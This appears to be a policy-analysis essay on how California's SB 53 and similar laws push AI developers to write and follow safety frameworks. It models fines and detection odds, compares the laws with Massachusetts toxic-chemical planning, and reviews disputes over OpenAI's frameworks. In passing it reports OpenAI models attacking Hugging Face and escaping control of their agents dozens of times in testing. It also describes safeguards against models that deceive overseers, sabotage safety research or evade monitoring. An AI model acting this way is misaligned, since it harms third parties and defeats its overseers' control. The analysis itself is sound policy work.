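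In its yearly review of SB 53's definitions, the Department of Technology has to favour tests that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute is hard for outsiders to verify, as the surprise at Anthropic's figures showed. Spending fits the criteria better, because companies budget in advance and auditors already check their accounts, although a conglomerate such as Google would have to decide how much of its research counts as general-purpose AI. The department can only recommend a change, and until the legislature acts, a developer that trains efficiently enough can keep its newest models outside the law.

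## When a duty to plan, or to follow the plan, changes what a developer does

For the models that a law does cover, the developer still decides how carefully to plan and whether to follow the plan when that becomes expensive. Coglianese and Lazer built a simple model of those two decisions. A legislator can use it to work out whether the law needs a duty to follow the plan as well as a duty to make one, and how large the penalties have to be.

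### The firm's two decisions

The model has four quantities:

- P1 is the penalty the firm expects if it doesn't plan.
- P2 is the penalty it expects if it plans but doesn't implement the plan.
- Cp is the cost of planning.
- M is what the firm itself gains or loses by implementing the plan, leaving penalties aside.

Both penalties are expected values, so a $10 million fine that the firm has a 10% chance of paying counts as $1 million. M is positive if the plan saves the firm money and negative if it costs more than it brings in. The firm learns M only by planning.

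The later decision is easiest to analyze first. Once the firm has a plan, it has already spent Cp, so that cost no longer affects its choice. It gets M if it implements the plan and −P2 if it doesn't, so it implements the plan if M > −P2. When M is negative, this means that following the plan costs less than the expected penalty for ignoring it.

Before planning, the firm knows only that it will later pick the better of those two results. Planning is therefore worth the expected value of the better result, minus the cost of planning, while not planning gives the firm −P1. So the firm plans if

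E[max(M, −P2)] − Cp > −P1

where E stands for the expected value, an average weighted by probability.

The model assumes that firms calculate carefully, but real firms often don't. Coglianese and Lazer mention an alternative in which managers stop looking for improvements once things seem good enough. A planning duty could then help just by drawing their attention to a hazard, even if the penalties were too small to matter to a calculating firm.

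### Which duty a law needs

Coglianese and Lazer sort firms into four scenarios by what they would do without any penalties.

| Scenario | Would the firm plan anyway? | Would it then implement the plan anyway? | Duty the law needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | None |
| B | No | Yes | Planning duty |
| C | Yes | No | Follow-through duty |
| D | No | No | Both |

A European scheme for environmental management relies on Scenario A. It gives firms guidelines but doesn't compel them to take part, and many have joined. Coglianese and Lazer warn that some firms may join such schemes only for the publicity.

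Massachusetts based its toxic chemicals law on Scenario B. Its legislators assumed that factories didn't expect to save enough to justify looking for savings, but would act on any they found. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 1997 survey in which about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, though the law didn't require them to.

In Scenario C, a firm looks for savings and finds a measure that would mostly benefit other people. It already has the knowledge but needs outside pressure to use it. Scenario D, which Coglianese and Lazer think is the most common, includes food safety. Investigators struggle to trace contaminated food to a particular plant, so a plant has too little reason to look for hazards or to fix them.

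Several frontier developers wrote frameworks before any law required them, so they evidently saw some benefit in having a plan, even if the benefit was partly publicity. That suggests scenario A or C, depending on what the framework requires. A company would probably protect its unreleased model weights even without a duty to, because doing so protects its own investment. But a company that delays a release to check whether the model deceives its overseers bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

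The scenarios also differ in how much officials have to understand. In Scenario B, they can mostly check effort, such as whether the firm hired trained people and studied the causes of its hazards. In Scenarios C and D, they have to judge whether the plan follows from the evidence, and then whether the firm follows the plan. Coglianese and Lazer expect that if officials can enforce plans but can't evaluate the planning, firms will write plans that minimise their own costs. California is close to that situation, because its attorney general can sue a developer for violating its framework, but no state body is responsible for judging whether the framework was any good.

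### A safeguard that costs $50 million

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to a safeguard that would delay a release at a net cost of $50 million, so M is −$50 million. If the developer skips the safeguard, there is a 20% chance that officials find out and collect a fine.

With a fine of $1 million and a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty, P2, is $0.2 million, and the developer skips the safeguard. Better detection wouldn't change that, because even certain detection would raise P2 only to $1 million. At a 20% chance of detection, a court would have to count 250 separate violations before P2 matched the cost of the safeguard.

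The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company that turns over $20 billion. With that fine, P2 is $120 million and the developer adopts the safeguard. The break-even chance of detection is about 8.3% ($50 million divided by $600 million).

| Fine if caught | Expected penalty at a 20% chance | Does the developer adopt the safeguard? | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
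| $1 million | $0.2 million | No | Impossible |
| $60 million | $12 million | No | 83% |
| $600 million | $120 million | Yes | 8.3% |

The table includes the middle row because the European Commission might well impose less than the maximum fine. If developers expect a tenth of the maximum, the fine no longer makes the safeguard worth its cost unless detection is very likely. The 20% also has to account for the chance that the Commission catches the developer but loses the case, since breaking a framework doesn't in itself infringe the AI Act.

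On these figures, California's fine amounts to an expected penalty of $0.2 million, which is enough to make a developer keep any commitment that costs less than that, such as publishing a report on time or running one more inexpensive test. It is too small to make a developer keep commitments that would delay a major product, which are probably the ones that matter most in preventing a catastrophe.

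### Losses other than the fine

A developer that breaks its framework may also lose customers, investors or staff. These losses belong in P2 if they depend on someone exposing the breach. In the example, with a 20% chance of exposure, the developer would adopt the safeguard only if the total loss on exposure reached $250 million. With a $1 million fine, the other losses would need to total $249 million, or about 1.2% of a year's turnover. A scandal could plausibly cost a company that much, so in a state with low fines, the risk of reputational damage may provide most of the incentive to comply.

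OpenAI's response after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that a developer can change what it does for reasons other than the fine. OpenAI says it paused some runs of its frontier models in its research clusters straight after the attack, and that meeting higher security standards has "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It also asked for a stronger SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had previously opposed the law. A $1 million fine is unlikely to explain either decision. Fear of another attack, embarrassment and the prospect of lawsuits are better explanations, though outsiders cannot tell which of them mattered.

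But OpenAI did all this after the attack became public. Reputation gave it less reason to act beforehand, when nobody outside the company could see the weakness. Customers can also discourage delay, because many want the newest model and will buy it from whoever releases it first. Part of the $50 million in the example is the business the developer would lose to a rival during the delay.

Other laws can also add to P2. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although the allegations resemble an SB 53 case.

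The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Reaching $50 million would take 20,000 such penalties. But the state also wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and the surrender of any profits from them, and either could cost far more than the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53. A developer deciding whether to skip a safeguard has to consider the laws behind this suit too, so it risks more in California than the SB 53 fine.

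### How a follow-through duty can make plans worse

A larger fine for not following a plan may make developers keep expensive promises, but it also makes planning less attractive to them. Raising P2 can never increase max(M, −P2), and it lowers that value whenever the developer would have preferred to ignore its plan.

In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million, and a 90% chance that it will uncover nothing worth doing. Planning is worth an expected $100,000 to the firm, so it will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that.

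Now suppose planning also has a 10% chance of uncovering a measure that would help only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value of planning to the firm falls by $200,000, to −$100,000. The firm would then prefer not to plan, so the public loses even the improvement that would have paid for itself.

A planning duty can offset this if P1 is large enough. If planning costs $40,000, the expected penalty for not planning must exceed $140,000. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a follow-through duty needs some planning requirement alongside it, even if that requirement only makes the firm's planning visible. In their terms, a follow-through duty on its own can turn a Scenario C firm, which plans willingly, into a Scenario D firm, which must be made to plan.

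The American AI laws require large developers both to write a framework and to follow it. But the penalty for not writing one mainly gets developers to produce a document. They still have a lot of control over how hard they investigate, how much they promise, and when they change the framework.

Investigating less is the hardest of these to detect. If a framework requires an expensive safeguard once a model can do something dangerous, a developer can avoid paying for it by never running a demanding test for that ability. Coglianese and Lazer similarly argue that a company that discovers a costly way to protect the public has a reason to hide it from the regulator. They suggest protecting whistleblowers, punishing firms that falsify data, and having a third party measure some of the data. SB 53 has versions of the first two but doesn't provide for independent measurement.

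A developer can also write a vague plan. A promise to take suitable precautions is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to run a named test and stop at a stated score. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI's own leaders judge what is sufficient, with advice from an internal group. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed what the framework requires and allows, and their paper's title gives their conclusion: *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

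Vague wording reduces P2 by giving the developer an argument in court, and this can stop even a very large fine from working. In the example with a $600 million fine, if the wording is loose enough for the developer to win 60% of the cases brought against it, the chance of paying falls from 20% to 8% and P2 falls from $120 million to $48 million. That is less than the $50 million cost of the safeguard, so the developer skips it.

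SB 53 didn't cause the vagueness that Coggins and colleagues found in OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI adopted the framework in April 2025 and the law took effect the following January. A developer may also have an honest reason to be vague, such as not yet knowing which test will matter next year. But the duty weakens the incentive to clarify the wording later, since each clarification gives the attorney general something more to enforce.

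Finally, a developer can revise the plan, an option that Coglianese and Lazer's model leaves out. If revising the plan costs $5 million in criticism and staff time, the developer will do that rather than spend $50 million on the safeguard. No increase in the fine will change that choice, and above a certain level, higher fines will only lead to more revisions.

A developer can revise its framework fairly easily under SB 53, which requires only that it publish and justify the change. Revision is harder under the EU code, because the framework has to stay adequate and a signatory can't simply delete an inconvenient promise. For this reason, a fine of 3% of turnover would probably achieve less in California than in the EU.

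But a rule against all revisions would be a mistake. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document" that the company expects to keep changing as it learns. If researchers discover that a test misses half of what a model can do, the developer ought to replace the test. Timing may help distinguish learning from evasion. Loosening a threshold a week before releasing a model that would have crossed it deserves more suspicion than loosening it after a published study.

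Older laws offer two partial remedies for these problems. One is to regulate how specific a plan must be. Massachusetts asks factories only for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The EPA's stricter chemical accident rule requires "clear instructions or steps" for eight topics, including start-up, normal operation and emergency shutdown. An AI law could similarly require developers to specify, for each threshold, a test, a result and the safeguard that follows, but let them choose all three.

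The other remedy is to protect companies that candidly examine their own conduct. When companies feared that officials would use their internal environmental audits against them, governments assured them that officials generally would not. A similar assurance might encourage AI developers to investigate risks they would otherwise avoid looking into. It would have to be narrow, though, because a developer's internal records may be the only proof that it ignored its own framework.

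### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating its framework. The dispute depended on the wording of one entry.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February. It was the first model the company launched that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a category for models that could remove obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI therefore applied the category as a precaution.

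The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's high cybersecurity risk level* reproduces the framework's requirements for a High rating in cybersecurity. These are security controls, safeguards against misuse when the public can use the model, and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that the model itself misbehaves, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

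The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

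OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The entry explains that a model able to get around monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk, and this explanation begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". But the line that requires the safeguards doesn't mention autonomy.

OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

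A forum post from April 2025, when OpenAI published the framework, is independent evidence that the ambiguity was real. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed the safeguards that a High cyber rating would trigger and added "probably" after the ones against misalignment. Its author had no stake in the later dispute. The post supports OpenAI's claim that a careful reader could be unsure, but it also shows that the problem was noticeable ten months before the release, when OpenAI could have fixed it with one sentence.

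Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking skills, gives OpenAI some support. The model completed none of the long attack scenarios and repeatedly lost track of what it was doing between stages. That is evidence of weak autonomy in hacking, but it doesn't show how long the model could work alone on ordinary software or research.

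OpenAI also used different burdens of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy even though it had no definitive test for that either. If it had applied the same precaution to both, it might have had to apply the safeguards under either reading of the entry. SB 53 doesn't specify which burden of proof to use, so whoever writes the framework chooses.

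The disputed safeguards concern large-scale use inside the company, so the date of the public release doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its commitment. To show a court that it did, the attorney general would have to know how many of OpenAI's staff and systems were using the model, for what, and under what controls.

No public ruling has followed, so the case doesn't establish a violation. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The case shows how much a few imprecise words can protect a developer. To collect a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, the attorney general would have to win one argument about grammar and another about measurement.

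### Publication as an aid to enforcement

The Midas Project had no inspectors and no right to demand documents, but it could make its accusation within days of the release because OpenAI had published both its framework and a report on the model. Nobody could have done the same to a Massachusetts factory, because the state treats factories' plans as confidential. Coglianese and Lazer note that this removes the pressure that local residents might otherwise apply.

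In the model, publication raises the chance of detection, which can change the developer's decision if the fine is large enough. Suppose officials alone would catch 5% of breaches, and outside readers raise that to 20%. With a $600 million fine, P2 rises from $30 million to $120 million, enough to make the developer adopt the $50 million safeguard. With a $1 million fine, P2 rises only from $50,000 to $200,000, which is too little to change the decision unless exposure also damages the company's reputation.

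Publishing a plan also gives a developer a reason to write vaguely. A specific promise in a confidential plan can embarrass a company only if an inspector reads it, whereas any journalist, competitor or former employee can read a promise on a website. Minimum rules on the content of plans are therefore more useful in a law that relies on publication, because without them the developers that promise the most expose themselves to the most criticism.

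A second accusation shows how a specific promise helps outside readers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to match the new laws and published in May 2026, committed the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The safety reports for GPT-5.6, its preview version and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

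Anyone can check whether a report contains a tier, so this accusation is much easier to assess than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document described how its practices matched the legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the older framework and placed Astra in the highest category for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework doesn't cover loss of control.

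OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, so their absence doesn't prove that it skipped the assessment. But the dispute shows that a company with two overlapping plans can also weaken a duty to follow its plans, by following one and arguing that the other merely describes it. A law could prevent this by requiring the developer to name one document as its binding framework and report on each model in that document's terms.

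Outside readers can catch only breaches that leave a public trace. They can see a missing tier or an unexplained change of wording, but not a test the company ran badly or a warning managers ignored. According to the attorney general's complaint over the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

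Even an official with legal powers may struggle to learn more. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are accurate, the chance of detecting a breach that happens entirely inside a company may be well below the 20% in the example. Below 8.3%, even the largest European fine, multiplied by the chance of detection, would be less than the cost of the safeguard.

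## Whether safety planning pays for itself as pollution planning often did

A low chance of detection matters less when a safeguard makes money for the firm. Many Massachusetts factories carried out their plans to use fewer toxic chemicals although the law didn't require them to, and the usual explanation is that the plans saved them money. A duty to plan for AI safety could also achieve a lot by itself if planning uncovers savings, but if it mostly uncovers expenses, the result will depend on the duty to carry out the plans.

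### Why using fewer chemicals can save money

A factory has to buy the toxic chemicals it uses. Suppose it buys 20,000 pounds of solvent a year, and 8,000 pounds evaporate or end up in waste drums. The factory has paid for those 8,000 pounds, and it may pay again to dispose of the waste. A change that keeps the solvent in the process reduces pollution and the amount the factory spends on solvent and disposal.

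The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires managers to look for such changes, on the assumption that they will adopt the profitable ones voluntarily. It covers facilities in certain industries that have at least ten full-time employees and use listed chemicals above a threshold, generally 10,000 or 25,000 pounds a year depending on the use. About 600 facilities qualified in the mid-1990s, according to *Benefit-Cost Analysis of the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act* (Currier and Van Atten, 1997), a study for a state institute that the act created. Every year, each facility reports its chemical use and pays a fee. The first plans were due in July 1994, with updates every two years.

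The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 11*, the planning section of the act, requires a factory to evaluate technologies, procedures and training that could reduce its use of toxic chemicals. The plan must name the ones the factory will adopt, with a schedule and the expected cost and savings of each. Six months before the deadline, the factory must ask all its employees for suggestions. But it doesn't have to keep to the schedule or meet any target for reductions.

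### What factories did with plans they could ignore

Coglianese and Lazer cite a 1997 survey in which about 80% of facilities reported carrying out some projects. One small project was enough to count, so the figure doesn't show how much the facilities did, and some might have done the same thing without the act. The figure also doesn't show how many of the projects saved money.

Currier and Van Atten faxed a questionnaire to 420 facilities, asking whether the act had changed their operating costs, and received 215 replies. Of those that replied, 40% said it had. Within that 40%, 64% reported savings, 28% reported increases, and the rest reported a mixture. So only about a quarter of all respondents reported lower costs, while about one in nine reported higher costs.

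Some of the savings were large, however. Scaled up to every facility under the act, total savings came to $88.2 million from 1990 to 1997, in 1995 dollars. Compliance cost $49.4 million, more than half of it in fees, and new equipment cost $27.1 million. The net gain was $11.7 million, or roughly $2,400 per facility per year. The study left out some fees that the legislature had diverted to other programmes, so the firms' own gain was smaller than this. It also did not count the value of better health, which was the main purpose of the act.

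The timing of the savings casts some doubt on the theory that planning produced them. Facilities credited the act with $6 million of savings in 1990, before they had filed their first chemical reports, and with $9.2 million in 1993, before the first plans were due. Some facilities may have started planning early, while others may have learned from tracking their chemicals or credited the act with changes they would have made anyway.

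Between 1993 and 1997, annual savings rose by $2.7 million, while the annual cost of new equipment rose by $5 million. By those figures, the projects that factories added once they had to plan cost more than they saved. The comparison is rough because the 1997 figures were forecasts and the number of facilities under the act was falling, and some of those that left may have eliminated a chemical and saved a lot. Still, the figures don't suggest that planning uncovered many easy savings.

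### The argument over free savings

In 1995, two groups of economists and business scholars disagreed over how often environmental rules pay for themselves. *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) argued that well-designed rules lead firms to innovate in ways that can partly or fully offset the cost of compliance. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, 2013) credits Porter with bringing this idea, now called the Porter hypothesis, into mainstream debate.

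Porter and van der Linde argue that firms miss some profitable changes because managers have limited attention and incomplete information. They are replying to the objection that a firm seeking profit should already have made every such change. Dow Chemical, for example, missed one until state and federal rules made it close some of its wastewater ponds. It then redesigned a process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year. Companies that joined a voluntary federal programme on energy use reported that nearly 80% of their lighting projects paid for themselves within two years.

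Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, considered such cases exceptional and called the offsets "minuscule relative to control costs". According to *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the exchange, they pointed out that the United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992 and recovered an estimated $2 billion at most.

The two sides partly measured different things. Porter and van der Linde collected success stories and acknowledged that nobody had made a broad count. The $102 billion covers pollution control of every kind, including equipment that treats waste after a factory produces it. Such equipment usually saves no raw material. Massachusetts targeted chemical use, where savings are more likely.

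Porter and van der Linde's argument also gives less support to a pure planning duty than to a strict standard. Dow was responding to a binding requirement, as was the Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewellery maker that faced closure for violating its discharge permits and then installed a water-recycling system that saved over $115,000 a year. Porter and van der Linde argue that strict rules produce more innovation than lax ones because a firm can satisfy a lax rule with a minor fix. By that reasoning, a law that lets firms ignore their plans should uncover fewer savings than a strict standard.

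Coglianese and Lazer note that a project isn't "win-win" if finding it costs the firm more than it saves. In Massachusetts, the average first plan cost $9,782, including about 124 hours of staff time. If ten factories each paid that much and only one found a saving, worth $50,000, that factory would come out ahead, but the ten together would have spent nearly $98,000 to save $50,000. Requiring firms to search pays for itself across an industry only if managers had been too pessimistic about what they would find. The Massachusetts totals suggest that they were, at most, a little too pessimistic.

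### Which AI safety measures pay the developer

Computing power is the closest thing a frontier developer has to solvent, and many safety measures use more of it. Some measures still benefit the developer in other ways.

| Measure | What the developer gains | What other people gain | Would it pay without a law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Rivals can't copy an expensive asset | Criminals can't use the model without safeguards | Yes, up to the developer's own loss |
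| Making the model more reliable | Customers will pay more for it | Fewer accidents | Usually |
| Preventing outputs that upset customers | Fewer lost contracts and lawsuits | Less everyday harm | Usually |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Some warning of a scandal | Early warning of a catastrophe | Only in part |
| Withholding a dangerous capability | Less blame for misuse | Less misuse | Rarely |
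| Delaying a release | Time to fix faults | Time to prepare defences | Rarely |

Even protecting model weights pays for itself only up to a point for a developer. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. A defence that reduces the chance of theft by one percentage point is then worth $20 million to the developer and $220 million to society. The developer would buy it at $15 million but not at $100 million, although its benefit to society would exceed either price.

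Markets do more to prevent everyday faults because customers notice them. A company whose chatbot insults its clients will complain or switch to another supplier, but someone who gets useful help with a weapon has no reason to do either.

A factory that studies its solvent use may find ways to save money, but testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities doesn't offer similar savings. A developer that tests whether its model can help make a pathogen pays for the test, and if the model can help, the developer has to consider further expenses.

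OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests how large these expenses can be. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in August, after its models hacked Hugging Face, the company said that stronger security for training and testing had taken "substantial engineering work" and that the new safeguards "require meaningful compute". It also paused some internal work on its Astra model until stronger controls were in place. That account includes no dollar figure, and a company under criticism has a reason to emphasise how much it is doing. But a developer also needs engineers and computing power to build its next model, so using them for security leaves less of both for that work.

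OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 doesn't show that the safeguards pay for themselves. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could protect OpenAI by raising costs for smaller competitors. In that case OpenAI would profit from the law rather than the safeguards. Kimura also thought the rules might be necessary.

But a rule that applies to every company can reduce the cost of caution. Porter and van der Linde note that regulation stops a firm from gaining ground on its competitors by avoiding an investment. Similarly, a developer that delays a release can lose business to rivals, but it would lose less if they had to wait too. The state AI laws do little to reduce this loss because they let each developer choose its own safeguards, so a cautious company can still lose customers to a less cautious one.

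Withholding a capability is costly to a developer when the capability also has legitimate uses. A company that checks its own software for weaknesses, for example, wants a model that knows how attackers break in, so removing this knowledge would make the product less useful to that customer.

The developer could remove only part of the knowledge, which would probably cost it fewer sales but leave the model able to do some hacking. Removing most of it would probably cost more, especially if that also made the model worse at ordinary programming.

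### The case that safety work pays

The best counterexample is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the technique partly to make AI systems do what people intend, which is the aim of alignment research. In 2022 OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. The technique then helped make chatbots a commercial success.

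Some current safety research could pay off similarly. A monitor that catches a model deceiving its developer might also catch an AI agent that falsely tells a customer it has finished a job. If so, developers may be underinvesting in safety even by their own standards, much as Porter and van der Linde think factories did. But a planning duty requires a developer to assess and manage the risks of its models, and research that pays off this way may fall outside the plan.

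Planning is more likely to reveal cheap fixes. A developer that maps its testing systems might find one with internet access it doesn't need, or two teams running the same evaluation. In Massachusetts, the most common changes were also modest. *Program assessment at the 20 year mark* (Massey, 2011) reports that 63% of 196 surveyed facilities frequently improved operation and maintenance to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, while 28% frequently redesigned or modified a production unit.

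Factory workers suggested some of the good ideas. At one facility, workers who handled drums of caustic solution proposed a bulk tank instead, which saved $70,000 a year in raw materials and spared them from handling 2,500 or more drums. The engineers who run an AI company's training and testing systems may know of similar improvements. The state AI laws require a framework to cover ten topics, but consulting staff isn't one of them. Legislators could copy Massachusetts's requirement to consult staff at little cost.

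### How much a first compulsory search would find

Factories found the most new options when they first planned. In Massey's survey, 70% of respondents said a first plan always or usually turned up new options. Most said planning became less useful with repetition, although nearly all still found something at times. In the 1997 evaluation, 67% of respondents named cost savings as a benefit, compared with 41% in Massey's survey. The two surveys covered different periods and respondents, but the drop fits Massey's explanation that factories took the "low-hanging fruit" early. Massachusetts now lets a factory do some other kinds of environmental planning instead once it has completed a plan and two updates.

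Leading AI developers had safety teams and written frameworks before any state made them plan. Their first compulsory plan may therefore be more like a factory's third or fourth pollution plan, with fewer improvements left to find. A company that is new to the frontier or has neglected safety probably has more to find.

Even an experienced developer can miss an important weakness, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. An earlier search would have revealed it, but the remedy was expensive, so the search would not have revealed a way to save money.

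New technology can also make it worthwhile to search again. Some Massachusetts facilities that had struggled to reduce their solvent use managed it only after sealed cleaning machines became available in the late 1990s. AI methods change faster than industrial cleaning methods, so repeated planning may stay useful for longer. For example, a new method could make a safeguard cheap a year after a developer rejected it as too expensive.

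### How much of the pollution result depended on savings

No study has measured what share of the fall in pollution came from projects that saved money. Bennear's estimate of an extra 30% cut in releases doesn't separate those projects from others. The Massachusetts surveys give only a rough range for how many facilities saved money. About a quarter reported lower costs when Currier and Van Atten asked for figures, and two-thirds named savings as a benefit in the 1997 evaluation.

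Factories had other reasons to act. Almost as many respondents in that evaluation named worker health and safety as named savings. Some facilities later reduced their use of lead to meet European rules on electronics. State advisers also helped. *The Effect of Providing On-site Technical Assistance for Toxics Use Reduction* (Reibstein, 2006) found that companies reduced their toxic use by an average of about 9% more after an adviser's visit than before. Massachusetts also claimed an 87% fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999, but Coglianese and Lazer note that many New England states beat the national average without a comparable planning law.

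In Massey's survey, 55% of respondents named high cost as a barrier to projects. Among those who described the equipment they had bought, about three-quarters of the investments were under $100,000 and a third were under $10,000. So a project didn't have to save money to go ahead, but it usually couldn't cost much. Most of the voluntary follow-through in Massachusetts probably depended on projects costing little.

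A planning duty alone could therefore lead AI developers to fix weaknesses that are cheap to fix and make improvements that customers value. It gives them little reason to delay a profitable model or withhold a capability that customers want, because those measures resemble the expensive projects that Massachusetts factories planned but did not carry out.

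## Turning voluntary safety commitments into law

Several developers had promised some of these expensive measures before any law existed. In their early frameworks, they committed to hold back a model, or even stop training, if their safeguards weren't ready. Legislators then copied much of the frameworks' form into law while the companies were revising the promises in them.

### From company policies to statutes

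In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. That September Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, a type of policy METR had proposed. The policy set out levels of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic defined the next level or two in detail and left the later ones mostly blank.

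OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 17 May. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, governments persuaded companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

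Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with a published policy in late 2025. At least eight signatories were missing from that list months after the deadline for publishing a policy, though METR may not have counted everything that companies published. The commitments carried no penalty for companies that published nothing.

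Anthropic had hoped that policies like its own would become industry standards and then shape legislation. In its review of how the policy had worked, Anthropic (2026) says this happened, citing SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. The CSIS comparison supports that account. It covers six state bills, the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine require a safety framework, its publication in some form, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. The bills that became law were the more modest ones that mirrored industry practice, and those that went well beyond it failed. None of the newer state bills, for instance, kept SB 1047's requirement for a shutdown capability.

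Legislators added things that the companies had left out. Anthropic's proposal was the only one of the nine without security measures such as protection for model weights, and the Seoul commitments had no protection for whistleblowers. California's law includes both security measures and whistleblower protection.

### What the companies changed

The advocacy group ARI claims that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises, but it doesn't name the companies or the cases. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The companies' own documents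 are better evidence of whether they have weakened their commitments.

Anthropic made the clearest change. Its original policy said that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these industry recommendations "unilaterally". It will follow them if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

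Anthropic's main reason is that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If one company paused and the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do research on the best models. Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Finally, a single company may be unable to provide some safeguards. The policy's higher levels called for protection against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report on securing model weights described as "currently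 not possible".

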